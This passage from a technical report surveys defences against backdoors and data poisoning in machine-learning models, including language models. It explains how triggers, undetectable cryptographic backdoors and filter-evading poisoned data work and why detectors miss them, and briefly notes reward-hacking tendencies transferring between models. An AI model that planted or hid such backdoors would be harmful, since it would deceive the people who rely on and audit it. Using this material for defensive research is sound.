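Those perfect scores depended on strong backdoors. Every trigger in that round had to work more than 95 per cent of the time. When the evaluators ran the four winning detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. In an earlier question-answering round, weaker backdoors had lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but an attacker who can try a trigger many times could accept a lower success rate to improve the chance of escaping detection.

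The scores are also weak evidence of how well the detectors would catch unfamiliar attacks. NIST, the US standards institute that hosted the contest, cautions that the scores apply only to the dataset tested. According to Reese and colleagues, teams had to do significant new work each time they moved a method to another kind of model. A website that downloads one filter has no collection of similar filters with known backdoors to tune a detector on.

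The programme also found "natural Trojans", weaknesses that arise in training without any tampering. If most of the cows in a classifier's training images are on grass, for example, the classifier may treat grass as evidence of a cow. A reconstructed patch may exploit such a shortcut, so finding one shows that the model has a weakness but doesn't prove that somebody planted it.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

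*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for the trigger in the model's own outputs, which avoids searching the whole vocabulary. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the backdoored models in the study reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and the model generates a message. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. On average, 42 to 95 per cent of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and task.

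The scanner then collects fragments that recur in these outputs, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and computes a score:

score = *a* × attention from prompt to fragment + *b* × entropy of the output + *c* × log-probability of the normal answer

A low score is suspicious. Attention measures how strongly one token influences the processing of another, and a trigger tends to have little influence on the prompt's tokens. Entropy measures uncertainty about the next token. It is 0 when one token is certain and about 6.9 when 1,000 tokens are equally likely. A trigger that forces a fixed sentence brings it close to 0. The last term falls when the fragment makes the model's normal answer unlikely. The full formula also penalises fragments that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.

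Finally, the scanner tests the ten lowest-scoring fragments. To check for backdoors that produce a fixed output, it gives the model 24 simple, unrelated questions with and without each fragment, and flags the model if a fragment makes the answers much more alike. To check for backdoors that make the model write insecure code, it flags the model if a fragment at least doubles the rate of security flaws.

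| Planted behaviour | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a fixed sentence | 36 of 41 (88%) | 0 of 13 |
| Writing insecure code | 5 of 6 (83%) | not reported |

In three of the five fixed-sentence failures, the scanner ranked pieces of the attacker's sentence above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring fragments. One of the five successes with insecure code came from a fragment of program code that didn't resemble the trigger. That fragment might also make a clean model write less secure code, but Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report testing this.

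The 41 models differed in size, design and training method, but all had the same trigger and target sentence, so they do not represent 41 different backdoors. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. If the true rate were 20 per cent, a test of 13 clean models would still produce no false alarms about one time in 18. Even a low rate matters when scanning a large collection. If 10 of 10,000 models had backdoors, a scanner with an 88 per cent detection rate and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would flag about 9 of them, along with about 100 clean models.

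The training data also made the scanner's task easier. Half of the fine-tuning examples for the fixed sentence were poisoned, which gave the models many chances to memorise the trigger. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents were a tiny share of the pretraining text, and nobody has shown that the scanner works on a model poisoned that way. The agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues taught through ordinary prose might be even harder to detect, because a conversation marker may not prompt the model to reproduce technical notes.

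Triggers that are not fixed phrases cause a further problem. *Lethe* (2025), a proposed defence, describes backdoors that respond to a topic, a writing style or several separate words that must all be present. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. The test used simpler sampling than the scanner, which uses 510 settings, so the result casts doubt on the scanner's premise but does not measure the scanner's detection rate.

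Knowing a backdoor's harmful behaviour in advance may not be enough to find a trigger based on meaning, such as the prompt implying a certain year. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for such triggers with this knowledge. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Microsoft lists other limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who can only send queries to a company's model can't use it. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, and has not been tried on models that also handle images.

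Current backdoors often respond to approximate triggers, which helps the tester. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also set off a backdoor. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model to ignore approximate triggers.

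### Removing a backdoor without damaging the model

A tester who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it. Pruning deletes neurons that seem to serve the backdoor, such as those that respond strongly to a reconstructed trigger. Fine-tuning on clean examples may overwrite the hidden behaviour. Both can damage normal performance, so TrojAI combined the two effects in one number:

fidelity = share of the attack's success removed × share of clean accuracy kept

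If a treatment cuts the attack success rate from 100 to 20 per cent and clean accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a model that had no backdoor, only the second factor counts. The following results are for image classifiers in a 2024 round:

| Treatment | Attack success rate afterwards | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, untampered models | Fidelity |
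|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Correcting internal numbers during use | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

Pruning did the most harm to models without backdoors, which is a serious drawback for an owner who isn't sure that a backdoor exists. The better method uses a second network to compare each incoming picture with 300 clean ones and adjust the model's internal numbers where they look wrong, leaving its weights unchanged. The team trained this network on 288 classifiers, half of them backdoored, with up to 20 poisoned pictures for each. In a related test, attacks still succeeded 18 per cent of the time, rising to 29 per cent when the reference pictures came from a different source. The method therefore depends on the second network being trained on similar attacks and on suitable clean data.

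Independent comparisons are less encouraging. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on defences and tested 16 defences against five attacks, with 2,798 successful runs. On small images in 100 classes, a fine-tuning method called NAD was the best overall. It left most types of network with an accuracy on clean images between the mid-60s and mid-70s per cent, but the attack still worked about 25 per cent of the time. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, NAD severely reduced accuracy on clean images.

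Only one defence worked well on ImageNet. It held the attack success rate to about 1 per cent or less, with 66 to 80 per cent accuracy on clean inputs. However, it filters the data before training, so it cannot help someone who has only the finished model. More than 73 per cent of the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed had tested their defences on two collections of small, simple pictures, which may explain why the published results looked better than these.

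The experiments on post-training showed that clean training removes some backdoors from language models but barely weakens others. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a finding by Hubinger and colleagues that adversarial training, which trains a model against unwanted behaviour using inputs designed to provoke it, even made backdoors harder to detect. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains.

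### A trigger that queries cannot find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that there are some backdoors that no practical test can detect. The attacker in their scenario is a contractor who trains the model and hands it to a customer.

The simplest version uses a secret checksum. The contractor divides the numbers in an input into *n* groups and chooses a secret bit, 0 or 1, for each group. The bit determines whether the group must have an even or odd count of non-negative numbers, and the backdoor activates only if every group meets its requirement. A given input passes by chance with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is about one in a trillion for *n* = 40. But the contractor can make any input pass by changing the sign of at most one number in each group. The weakness of this version is that the model contains the secret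 bits, so the customer could read them.

A digital signature solves this problem. The owner of a secret signing key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Without the secret key, nobody can produce a valid signature for a new message in a realistic amount of time. The contractor keeps the secret key and builds only the public key and the checking procedure into the model.

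The backdoored filter then treats every input as three parts: the main content *w*, one bit *y* for the answer the attacker wants, and a space *σ* for a signature. Its output is:

- *y*, if *σ* is a valid signature of *w* and *y* together
- the honest filter's answer, otherwise

To get an abusive input through, the contractor sets *y* to "harmless", signs *w* and *y* with the secret key, and writes the signature into *σ*. In a picture, the signature could be encoded in tiny changes to the pixels, but a comment has no equivalent place for it.

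To notice the backdoor by sending queries, a tester would have to find an input on which the two filters differ, which means forging a signature. The proof therefore holds for every efficient test, including ones nobody has invented yet. It assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, a standard assumption in cryptography. ImpNet's 300-bit trigger is also impossible to guess, but anyone who captures it can reuse it. A signature is valid only for the content it signs, so even someone who has seen many triggered inputs can't make a new one.

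A customer who can read the model's weights and structure may still spot the signature checker, although they couldn't activate it. Fine-tuning might not remove the checker. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any network can be rebuilt, with one extra layer, to give the same answers but never change under gradient-based training. The method resembles a majority vote among three copies of a component, where a small change to one copy doesn't alter the result, so the gradient for each weight is zero. But a customer might become suspicious if fine-tuning had no effect on the whole model.

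### Hiding a backdoor from someone who can see the weights

The 2022 paper also proves a stronger result for two simple kinds of network. One of them computes:

score = sum over all features of *wᵢ* × cos(2π(*gᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*))

Here *x* is the input, and *gᵢ* · *x* is a weighted sum of its numbers. The software draws *gᵢ* and *bᵢ* at random, and training adjusts only the weights *wᵢ*. The sign of the score determines the label.

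The contractor chooses a secret key *k* and draws each *gᵢ* so that *gᵢ* · *k* is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to any input shifts every cosine by half a turn. Since cos(*θ* + π) = −cos *θ*, a score of 0.7 becomes about −0.7 and the label changes, whatever weights training produced.

Each *gᵢ* looks random on its own. Telling the whole set from truly random numbers would require solving problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, that cryptographers believe to be hard. The customer can inspect every weight and all the training data without finding the backdoor. The contractor can even run the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data, because only the random numbers are tampered with. The second construction, for a network with one layer of a more common type, assumes that a different problem is hard. In the cosine network, the same key works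 on every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues extended the result to deep networks by assuming that honest developers scramble their models before release to protect trade secrets. The scrambling uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method that makes any two programs of equal size and identical behaviour impossible to tell apart efficiently. The attacker converts the network into a logic circuit, adds a backdoor, scrambles the circuit and converts it back into a network.

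The theorem doesn't apply if developers release ordinary weights, because an obfuscated model would itself look unusual. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that known obfuscation methods are also far too slow for practical use. For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues also need a way to hide a secret message in natural-looking text, instead of the tiny numerical changes that work in pictures.

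Bogdanov and colleagues' own theorem covers networks with a random, fixed first layer and the other restrictions described earlier. The contractor picks a secret list *z* of +1s and −1s, then draws the rows of the first layer at random while keeping each row's product with *z* almost zero. For example, if *z* is (1, 1, 1) and a row is (0.5, −1.2, 0.7), the product is 0.5 − 1.2 + 0.7 = 0. Adding *z* to an input therefore barely changes the output.

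Even a tester with unlimited computing power can't reliably detect this backdoor. Such a tester could find *z* by trying every possibility, but random layers that nobody tampered with also have lists with this property, so finding one doesn't prove that anybody planted it. If the first layer compresses *n* numbers into *m*, a test can do better than guessing by roughly √(*m*/*n*), ignoring slower-growing factors, or about 0.1 when *n* is 100 times *m*. Unlike a usual trigger, the backdoor doesn't let the attacker choose the output.

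### Defences that don't need to detect anything

The owner of a model may be able to disable a backdoor even if tests can't find it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the owner use randomised smoothing, which averages the model's answers over noisy copies of each input. If the noise is much larger than the change the attacker makes to the input, the trigger should lose its effect. The owner has to know roughly how large that change can be, and more noise makes the model's normal answers worse.

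Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, proved that an owner can sometimes weaken or remove even an undetectable backdoor, using only queries. Their method uses random self-reducibility, which means that the correct answer for one input can be computed from the answers for random inputs. Suppose the correct answer is always twice the input, and the owner wants the answer for 5. The owner picks a random number, say 3, queries the model on 8 (5 + 3) and 3, and subtracts the answers to get 16 − 6 = 10. The model never receives the original input, so a trigger hidden in that input has no effect. Whatever the attacker did to the model, the guarantee requires the true answers to have a suitable structure, which nobody has shown for the harmfulness of comments.

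In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (2024), Christiano and colleagues studied when a defender can recognise a triggered input. In their formal game, the attacker must be able to plant a backdoor for a randomly chosen trigger, and the defender must decide whether a given input is that trigger. They proved that an efficient defence exists whenever the model belongs to a class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. The defender labels ordinary inputs with the suspect model, trains a fresh model on them, and checks whether the two models disagree on the suspicious input. The fresh model is unlikely to have the backdoor, because a random trigger almost never appears among ordinary inputs. They also proved that no efficient defence exists for general programs of moderate size if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible.

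### Which real attacks the theorems cover

All the undetectable constructions require the attacker to control how the model is built or trained. Someone who only posts comments can't install a signature checker or choose the first layer's random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues expected that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable, because existing statistical tests can find traces of them. The theorems therefore don't imply that testers must miss the backdoors that Souly, Hu and their colleagues planted with web documents, although no current test reliably finds all of them.

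The signature result matters most to a website that buys access to a filter and can only send it comments, or that downloads a compiled filter it can't read. A dishonest supplier could add a signature check much as ImpNet adds its branch, and no amount of querying would find the trigger. If the supplier hands over readable weights, the proofs cover only networks with fixed random layers or models that everyone expects to be scrambled, which excludes ordinary language models and most comment filters.

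## Why is it costly to audit training data?

A developer who can't rule out a backdoor by testing the finished model can read through the stored training data for poisoned documents, but they are hard to find because they can be so rare. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens, and 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor it. If documents average 1,000 tokens, that corpus has 260 million of them, or about a million clean documents for each poisoned one.

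In a corpus of about 260 million documents, a filter that caught every poisoned document and wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of the clean ones would flag about 260,000. Checking those at a minute each would take one person about 4,300 hours, more than two years of full-time work, and only about one in a thousand would be poisoned. Reading the whole corpus at that pace would take 4.3 million hours. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call thorough inspection of every example impractical at such volumes in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*.

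Instead of reading the flagged documents, the developer can discard all 260,000. This would lose 0.1 per cent of the data, which would rarely matter. The loss could matter if most of the false alarms were in one kind of text. For example, a comment filter trained without any odd-looking comments might never learn the slang that people use for abuse.

The filter doesn't have to be perfect either. With 100 poisoned documents, Souly's attack failed, so removing 150 of the 250 would have stopped it. The attacker can respond by posting more:

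documents the attacker must post = documents the attack needs ÷ (1 − share the filter catches)

If an attacker needs 250 poisoned documents to get through, a filter that catches 60 per cent of them raises the number the attacker must plant to 625, and one that catches 99 per cent raises it to 25,000. But it is hard to build a filter that catches a large share of poison nobody has described. A simple statistical test could pick out Souly's poisoned documents, because they ended in hundreds of random tokens, but it would miss the technical notes that Hu and colleagues used to backdoor an agent.

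### Searching for outliers

Two methods from 2018 search for poisoned examples when the trigger is unknown. Both train a model on the suspect data and then examine how it processes each example.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, assumed that a network learns to react strongly to a trigger, because the trigger predicts the attacker's label so well. Their method takes all the examples with one label and records the numbers that a late layer computes for each. It subtracts the average and finds the direction in which the results vary most. Each example then gets a score:

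outlier score = (distance from the average along that direction)²

For each label, the developer removes the highest-scoring examples. The number removed is 1.5 times the maximum number of poisoned examples the developer thinks that label could contain. The developer then trains a new model on the remaining data.

Suppose 100 comments are labeled "harmless", of which 95 are clean and five are poisoned. Along the chosen direction, the clean comments sit at 0 and the poisoned ones at 10, so the average is 0.5. Each comment's score is its squared distance from that average, which is 0.25 for the clean comments and 90.25 for the poisoned ones. Removing the seven highest-scoring comments eliminates all five poisoned comments and two clean ones.

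The method depends on finding the right direction. In this example, the poison adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 4.75 to the variance, which could well exceed the natural variation among clean comments. If only one comment in a million were poisoned, it would add about 0.0001, and the direction of greatest variation would probably reflect something else, such as the topic. Tran and colleagues proved that their method separates the two groups if:

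(distance between the group averages)² ≥ 6*σ*² ÷ share of poison

Here *σ* is an upper limit on the spread within each group in any direction. To meet the condition, the groups' averages must be about 11*σ* apart if 5 per cent of the examples are poisoned, and about 2,450*σ* apart if one in a million is. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, but the guarantee weakens quickly as poison becomes rarer.

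Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures to a class of 5,000. In the main results, their method for removing the poison missed at most 7 of the 500. In its worst case, it missed 57 of the 250. After retraining, pictures containing the attacker's trigger fooled the network at most 0.8 percentage points more often than they fooled an untampered network. The developer had to train the network twice and discard 7.5 or 15 per cent of the pictures in every class, including classes with no poison.

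Activation clustering also compares examples that share a label. A poisoned comment and a clean one may both count as harmless, but the network reaches that answer for different reasons. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, recorded the last hidden layer's numbers for each example, compressed them to ten and split each label's examples into two groups of similar ones. (This team is separate from the two led by other Chens that planted backdoors in face recognition and through compilers.)

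The splitting step always produces two groups, even in clean data, so the developer still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Clean classes tended to split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while poison formed a small group of its own. A more reliable check was to train another model without the suspicious group and have it classify that group. The new model mostly gives clean examples the label they already had, but gives mislabelled examples their correct label.

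In a test similar to the comment filter, the researchers added a signature to positive film reviews, labelled them negative and mixed them in until they made up about a tenth of the negative reviews. The method separated all the poisoned reviews from the clean ones. Typical words in the smaller, poisoned group included "good" and "fun", which would have made a human reviewer suspicious because the reviews were labelled negative.

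Both methods sort examples by label, and pretraining text has no labels. In the methods' tests, poisoned examples also made up at least 5 per cent of a class.

### Later tests

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral method on poisoned pictures whose labels looked correct. The test applied the method only to the class known to contain the 100 poisoned pictures and used it to remove 135 pictures. For most pairs of classes, the method removed none of the poisoned pictures, although removing 135 at random would have caught about 15.

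Abad and colleagues tested spectral signatures on small pictures in 100 classes. Averaged over several attacks and networks, triggers still worked 41 per cent of the time when 0.5 per cent of the data was poisoned, and 95 per cent of the time at 20 per cent. The filter that had done so well on ImageNet cut the attacks' success but left clean accuracy at only 9 to 13 per cent. Abad and colleagues used each method's default settings, so careful tuning might have helped.

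Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, measured how much tuning matters for the spectral method. They poisoned models that describe what code does, so that a trigger produced a fixed, reassuring description. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100 per cent of the time. They tried 28 versions of the method, which differed in how many directions they examined, how much data they removed and which model supplied the numbers.

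| Trigger | Share of poison | Attack success, usual settings | Attack success, best settings found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same useless code each time | 5% | 98% | 28% |
| The same useless code each time | 10% | 100% | 42% |
| Useless code that varies | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Useless code that varies | 10% | 100% | 99% |
| Names changed to suit the code | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Names changed to suit the code | 10% | 39% | 14% |

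At a poison share of 1 per cent, both the usual and the best settings stopped all three attacks. This is encouraging, but 1 per cent is still about 10,000 times the share in the opening example. The best settings also depended on the amount of poison, since examining ten or more directions worked much better at 1 per cent, while three or fewer worked slightly better at higher shares.

A defender doesn't know what share of the examples is poisoned. Le and colleagues found the best settings by testing the trigger on retrained models, which a defender can't do either. They recommend a measure that takes less computation, the proportion of the remaining examples that are clean, but a defender would need to know which examples are poisoned to calculate it. Their experiments took 1,260 hours on a high-end graphics processor, for models that are small by current standards.

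### Poison that reads like ordinary text

Wrong labels help both 2018 methods find poisoned examples, but clean-label poisoned examples have correct labels. Poisoned prose can be just as hard to spot, because a false statement in a technical note looks like any other statement.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, removed every visible reference to the attacker's target from poisoned training data. They told a language model to feel warmly towards a target, such as the United Kingdom, while writing short answers to 52,000 everyday requests. They then deleted any answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target, such as "Parliament", or in which another model detected favourable sentiment. Other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers, such as "59°" for a temperature conversion, still began to name the target as their favourite.

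Keyword and language-model filters flagged at most 6 per cent of these answers, even when the researchers told the filtering model exactly how the attack worked and what it targeted. Two of the filters flagged 3.6 and 7.8 per cent of a clean dataset, so the poison looked no more suspicious than clean text. The same kinds of filter caught every example of an older attack that used a fixed trigger word.

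The next table shows how often one student model, GPT-4.1 mini, named the target after different treatments of its training data. Students trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Target | 10% removed at random | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Every answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 56% | 72% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 64% | 78% | 24% |
| Stalin | 59% | 49% | 65% | 22% |
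| United Kingdom | 36% | 30% | 36% | 52% |

For this student, paraphrasing at least halved the effect for three of the four targets, although Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions as marginal. The two 2018 methods had little chance because an outlier search needs a clean majority to compare the poison with, and every answer in the dataset was poisoned. The researchers also took the numbers for each answer from a separate, general-purpose model instead of one trained on the suspect data.

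The attack's strength depended on the share of poisoned answers in the dataset, not their number. Mixing 2,000 poisoned answers with 3,000 clean ones worked about as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000. Someone who can slip only a few hundred documents into a web corpus would therefore gain little from the attack. It is more dangerous to a developer who gets a whole fine-tuning dataset from one supplier. The researchers did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot the poisoned answers.

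### Traits that pass through unrelated data

*Phantom Transfer* builds on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. A teacher model is told to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction, but it can become much more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

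Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student started as the same model, but almost no effect when a different model had written the numbers. They explained this mathematically. If the teacher differs only slightly from the student's starting point, training the student to imitate the teacher on text about any subject tends to move the student's weights in the direction the teacher's weights moved, which can give the student the teacher's trait.

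Researchers disagree about how strict the conditions are. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the teacher and student models must share their starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) showed that small models can pick up the preference without sharing them, though the effect is much weaker. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students picked up more of the preference than any comparison student trained on neutral numbers, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data both differed, 19 per cent did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

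Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their tests it appeared only when they trained an adapter of a suitable size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model named the wolf 50 per cent of the time with the system prompt used in training, 13 per cent without it, and 9 per cent before training. However, Tang and colleagues transferred a preference while training all the weights of a small model, so the adapter can't be the whole explanation.

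The most troubling result for an auditor is that much of the signal can lie in frequencies across the whole dataset, where reading line by line would reveal nothing. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies, and 40 to 92 per cent of the effect remained in one family of models and 5 to 36 per cent in another. To detect such a signal, an auditor would need a clean dataset from the same teacher for comparison.

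Preferences for animals are harmless, but *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor and a tendency to hack in an agent's test environment also passed to students this way, though the result was sensitive to the exact setup. Researchers have begun to look for defences. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes methods that pick out the suspicious part of a dataset or compare averages over whole datasets. Another method combines models trained on several datasets, so that a trait present in only a few of the datasets doesn't show in the models' combined answers, although individual models still learn it.

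### Outvoting the poison

Voting can also protect a model without anyone identifying the poisoned examples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) made this protection a guarantee. A fixed formula assigns each training example to one of *k* parts based only on the example's content. The developer trains a separate model on each part, and the models vote on every new input.

Adding or removing one example changes one part, so it changes at most one vote. If that vote moves from the leading answer to the runner-up, the leader loses one and the runner-up gains one, and the lead shrinks by two. Ignoring ties:

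poisoned examples tolerated = lead in votes ÷ 2

Suppose 1,000 comment filters vote 780 to 220 that a comment is harmful. If each poisoned training comment can switch at most one vote, the lead of 560 means that up to 280 of them could not have changed the result. Switching 250 votes, for example, would still leave the count at 530 to 470. If the original vote had been 700 to 300, the same switch would make it 450 to 550 and let the comment through.

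Tolerating 250 poisoned examples takes a lead of about 500 votes. That requires at least 500 models, and with only that many, they would have to agree almost unanimously. An attacker who alters existing examples instead of adding new ones does twice the damage, since each alteration removes one example and inserts another. The guarantee covers backdoors as well as attacks on a single chosen input, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), but only if the trigger wouldn't have worked without the poison. Even then, the guarantee is only that the answer matches the one clean data would have produced, which may be wrong.

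Training 500 models doesn't have to cost 500 times as much as training one, because each is trained on only a five-hundredth of the data. But having less data lowers each model's quality. In the opening example, each part would contain 520 million tokens. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per weight, that is enough for a model with 26 million weights, while the whole corpus could support one with 13 billion. If the developer used larger models anyway, they would have to run all 500 for every answer.

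In Levine and Feizi's results, the strength of the guarantee depends heavily on the task. For at least half of the test pictures, it covered more than 500 added or removed training examples for handwritten digits, 20 for German traffic signs, and only nine for small colour photographs in ten classes. Models that each learn from a small share of the photographs disagree too often for one answer to gain a large lead.

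Researchers have since tried to get stronger guarantees from the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gives each example to several models in a planned pattern. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) gets strong guarantees from few parts by calculating how each model would respond to changed labels, but it applies only to attackers who change labels, and its exact method requires very wide networks. There may be little more to gain against general poisoning. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), voting over parts is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the paper's unproved conjecture is right and the models learn as efficiently as possible from their data.

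The guarantee assumes that a single poisoned example can compromise a model, which is very pessimistic for language models. If each of 500 models needed 250 poisoned documents, as Souly's did, an attacker would have to compromise 251 of them with about 63,000 documents, all placed in the parts of the training data those models use. Nobody has tested this, and models much smaller than Souly's might need a different number of documents.

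There is some evidence that voting works better in practice than in theory. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes an attack that manipulated 10 per cent of the preference data used in post-training to make a model bring up a chosen subject. With 20 models voting on each token, the attack's success rate fell from 35.7 to 1.5 per cent for one subject and from 24.3 to 1.6 per cent for another. But the attack had worked on single models less than half the time, and a majority vote suppresses behaviour that most voters don't show, so it would not stop a backdoor that worked nearly every time in every model.

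A website could make voting practical by fine-tuning hundreds of small filters from one pretrained model, each on a separate share of its comments. The guarantee would then cover only poison in those comments, because poisoned pretraining data could sway every filter's vote.

### Records of where the data came from

Keeping provenance, a checkable record of where data came from and what happened to it, costs much less than any of these methods. A fixed snapshot is a stored copy of the dataset that nobody changes. A file hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. If the hash function is secure, an attacker can't realistically make a different file with the same hash. A source record lists who supplied each document, when the developer collected it and how it was later changed.

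| Measure | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed snapshot | Changes to a web page after the developer has copied it | Poison that was on the page at the time |
| File hash | Swapping or altering a file after somebody recorded its hash | Poison in the original file |
| Source record | Further use of a supplier after somebody has found poison in its data | Poison that nobody has found, or that comes from many apparently separate suppliers |

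If a token takes up about four bytes, the 260-billion-token corpus is roughly a terabyte. One computer could hash it at 500 megabytes a second in just over half an hour, while reviewing the flagged documents would take 4,300 hours.

Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could buy expired domains and put new pictures at the old addresses. Checking hashes would stop this, because the new pictures wouldn't match the hashes of the originals. But when a dataset is only a list of web addresses, the check can also remove much of the data. By 2022, a developer who rejected every mismatch would have lost 43 per cent of LAION-400M. Distributing a fixed snapshot would avoid that loss, where copyright and privacy allow it. Neither measure stops an attacker who edits a Wikipedia article just before it is copied, because the snapshot would include the edit and the hash would be computed from the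 edited article.

Source records are most useful once an auditor suspects poisoning. If the auditor finds one poisoned document, the developer can use them to remove everything from the same supplier and retrain. Finding that first document is still the hard part. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues note that an earlier defence based on provenance judged data by its effect on the model's performance. That test doesn't reveal a backdoor, because the defender has no examples containing the trigger.

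Records of each document's source could also make voting cheaper. If the developer sends all documents from one source to the same model, 250 poisoned pages on one website can change only one vote, and a lead of three votes is enough to withstand them. The proof is the same, with a whole source in place of a single example. An attacker could get around this by using many sources, and expired domains are cheap. The models' shares of the data would also be very uneven, since all of Wikipedia would go to a single model.

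## Why is it costly to audit training code and compilers?

Even if the website can trace every comment in its training data, malicious software could still plant a backdoor while training or compiling the filter, so the obvious precaution is to read that software's code.

### Reading the code

Reading a training library is slow, even though it is much smaller than a web corpus. If the library has a million lines and a careful reviewer covers 200 an hour, one reading takes 5,000 hours, and every later change needs another review. In 2020, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov described manual review as the only defence open-source machine-learning frameworks had against malicious changes, because the automatic tests checked only the format of the loss.

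An honest mistake later showed how much such tests can miss. In October 2024, Hugging Face announced in *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* that it was correcting the loss in Transformers, one of the three libraries that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had examined. To save memory, developers often split a batch into pieces and combine the results. The software averaged the loss over the tokens in each piece and then averaged the pieces, which gave tokens in short pieces too much weight. Suppose one piece has a single token with a loss of 4, and another has three tokens with a loss of 2 each:

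correct average = (4 + 2 + 2 + 2) ÷ 4 = 2.5

average of the two pieces = (4 + 2) ÷ 2 = 3

Both answers are a single number, so a test that checks only their format passes either way. Hugging Face, one of the three libraries, has since added tests that compare loss values.

A test that checks the loss value could catch a crude blind backdoor, because the attack adds a term to the loss. It would probably miss a version that activates only when the model has nearly finished learning, since such tests usually run on small, untrained models.

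Static analysis tools examine code without running it, and the usual ones look for known kinds of mistake, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Clifford and colleagues point out that code like theirs contains no such mistake. It does something its owner doesn't want, but the tool has no description of what the owner wants. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose comparing the sequence of calculations with a signed reference copy, which supplies that description. But an expert has to build and check the reference for each model, and the method assumes that the attacker altered only the loss code.

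Tools that run the code do better against ordinary backdoors. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes Lily, which tests a new version of a program for ten minutes on automatically generated inputs. Lily records the program's system calls (requests to the operating system, for instance to open a file or start another program). It raises an alarm if an input produces a combination of calls that is unusual for the new version and that the old version doesn't produce on the same input.

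In tests on 13 open-source projects, Lily caught 90 per cent of backdoored changes and raised false alarms on 0.2 per cent of safe ones. For whole releases, which bundle many changes, it caught 83 per cent and raised false alarms on 4.3 per cent. If one change in 100,000 were malicious, reviewers would get about 200 false alarms for each real one. They may be able to manage that many, because Lily narrows each alarm to fewer than a dozen lines.

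But Lily would probably miss a malicious loss function. Kokkonis and colleagues reason that any meaningful backdoor must make system calls, because a program can't affect anything outside itself without them. A malicious loss function needs no system calls of its own, because it changes some arithmetic and the training software saves the altered weights as usual.

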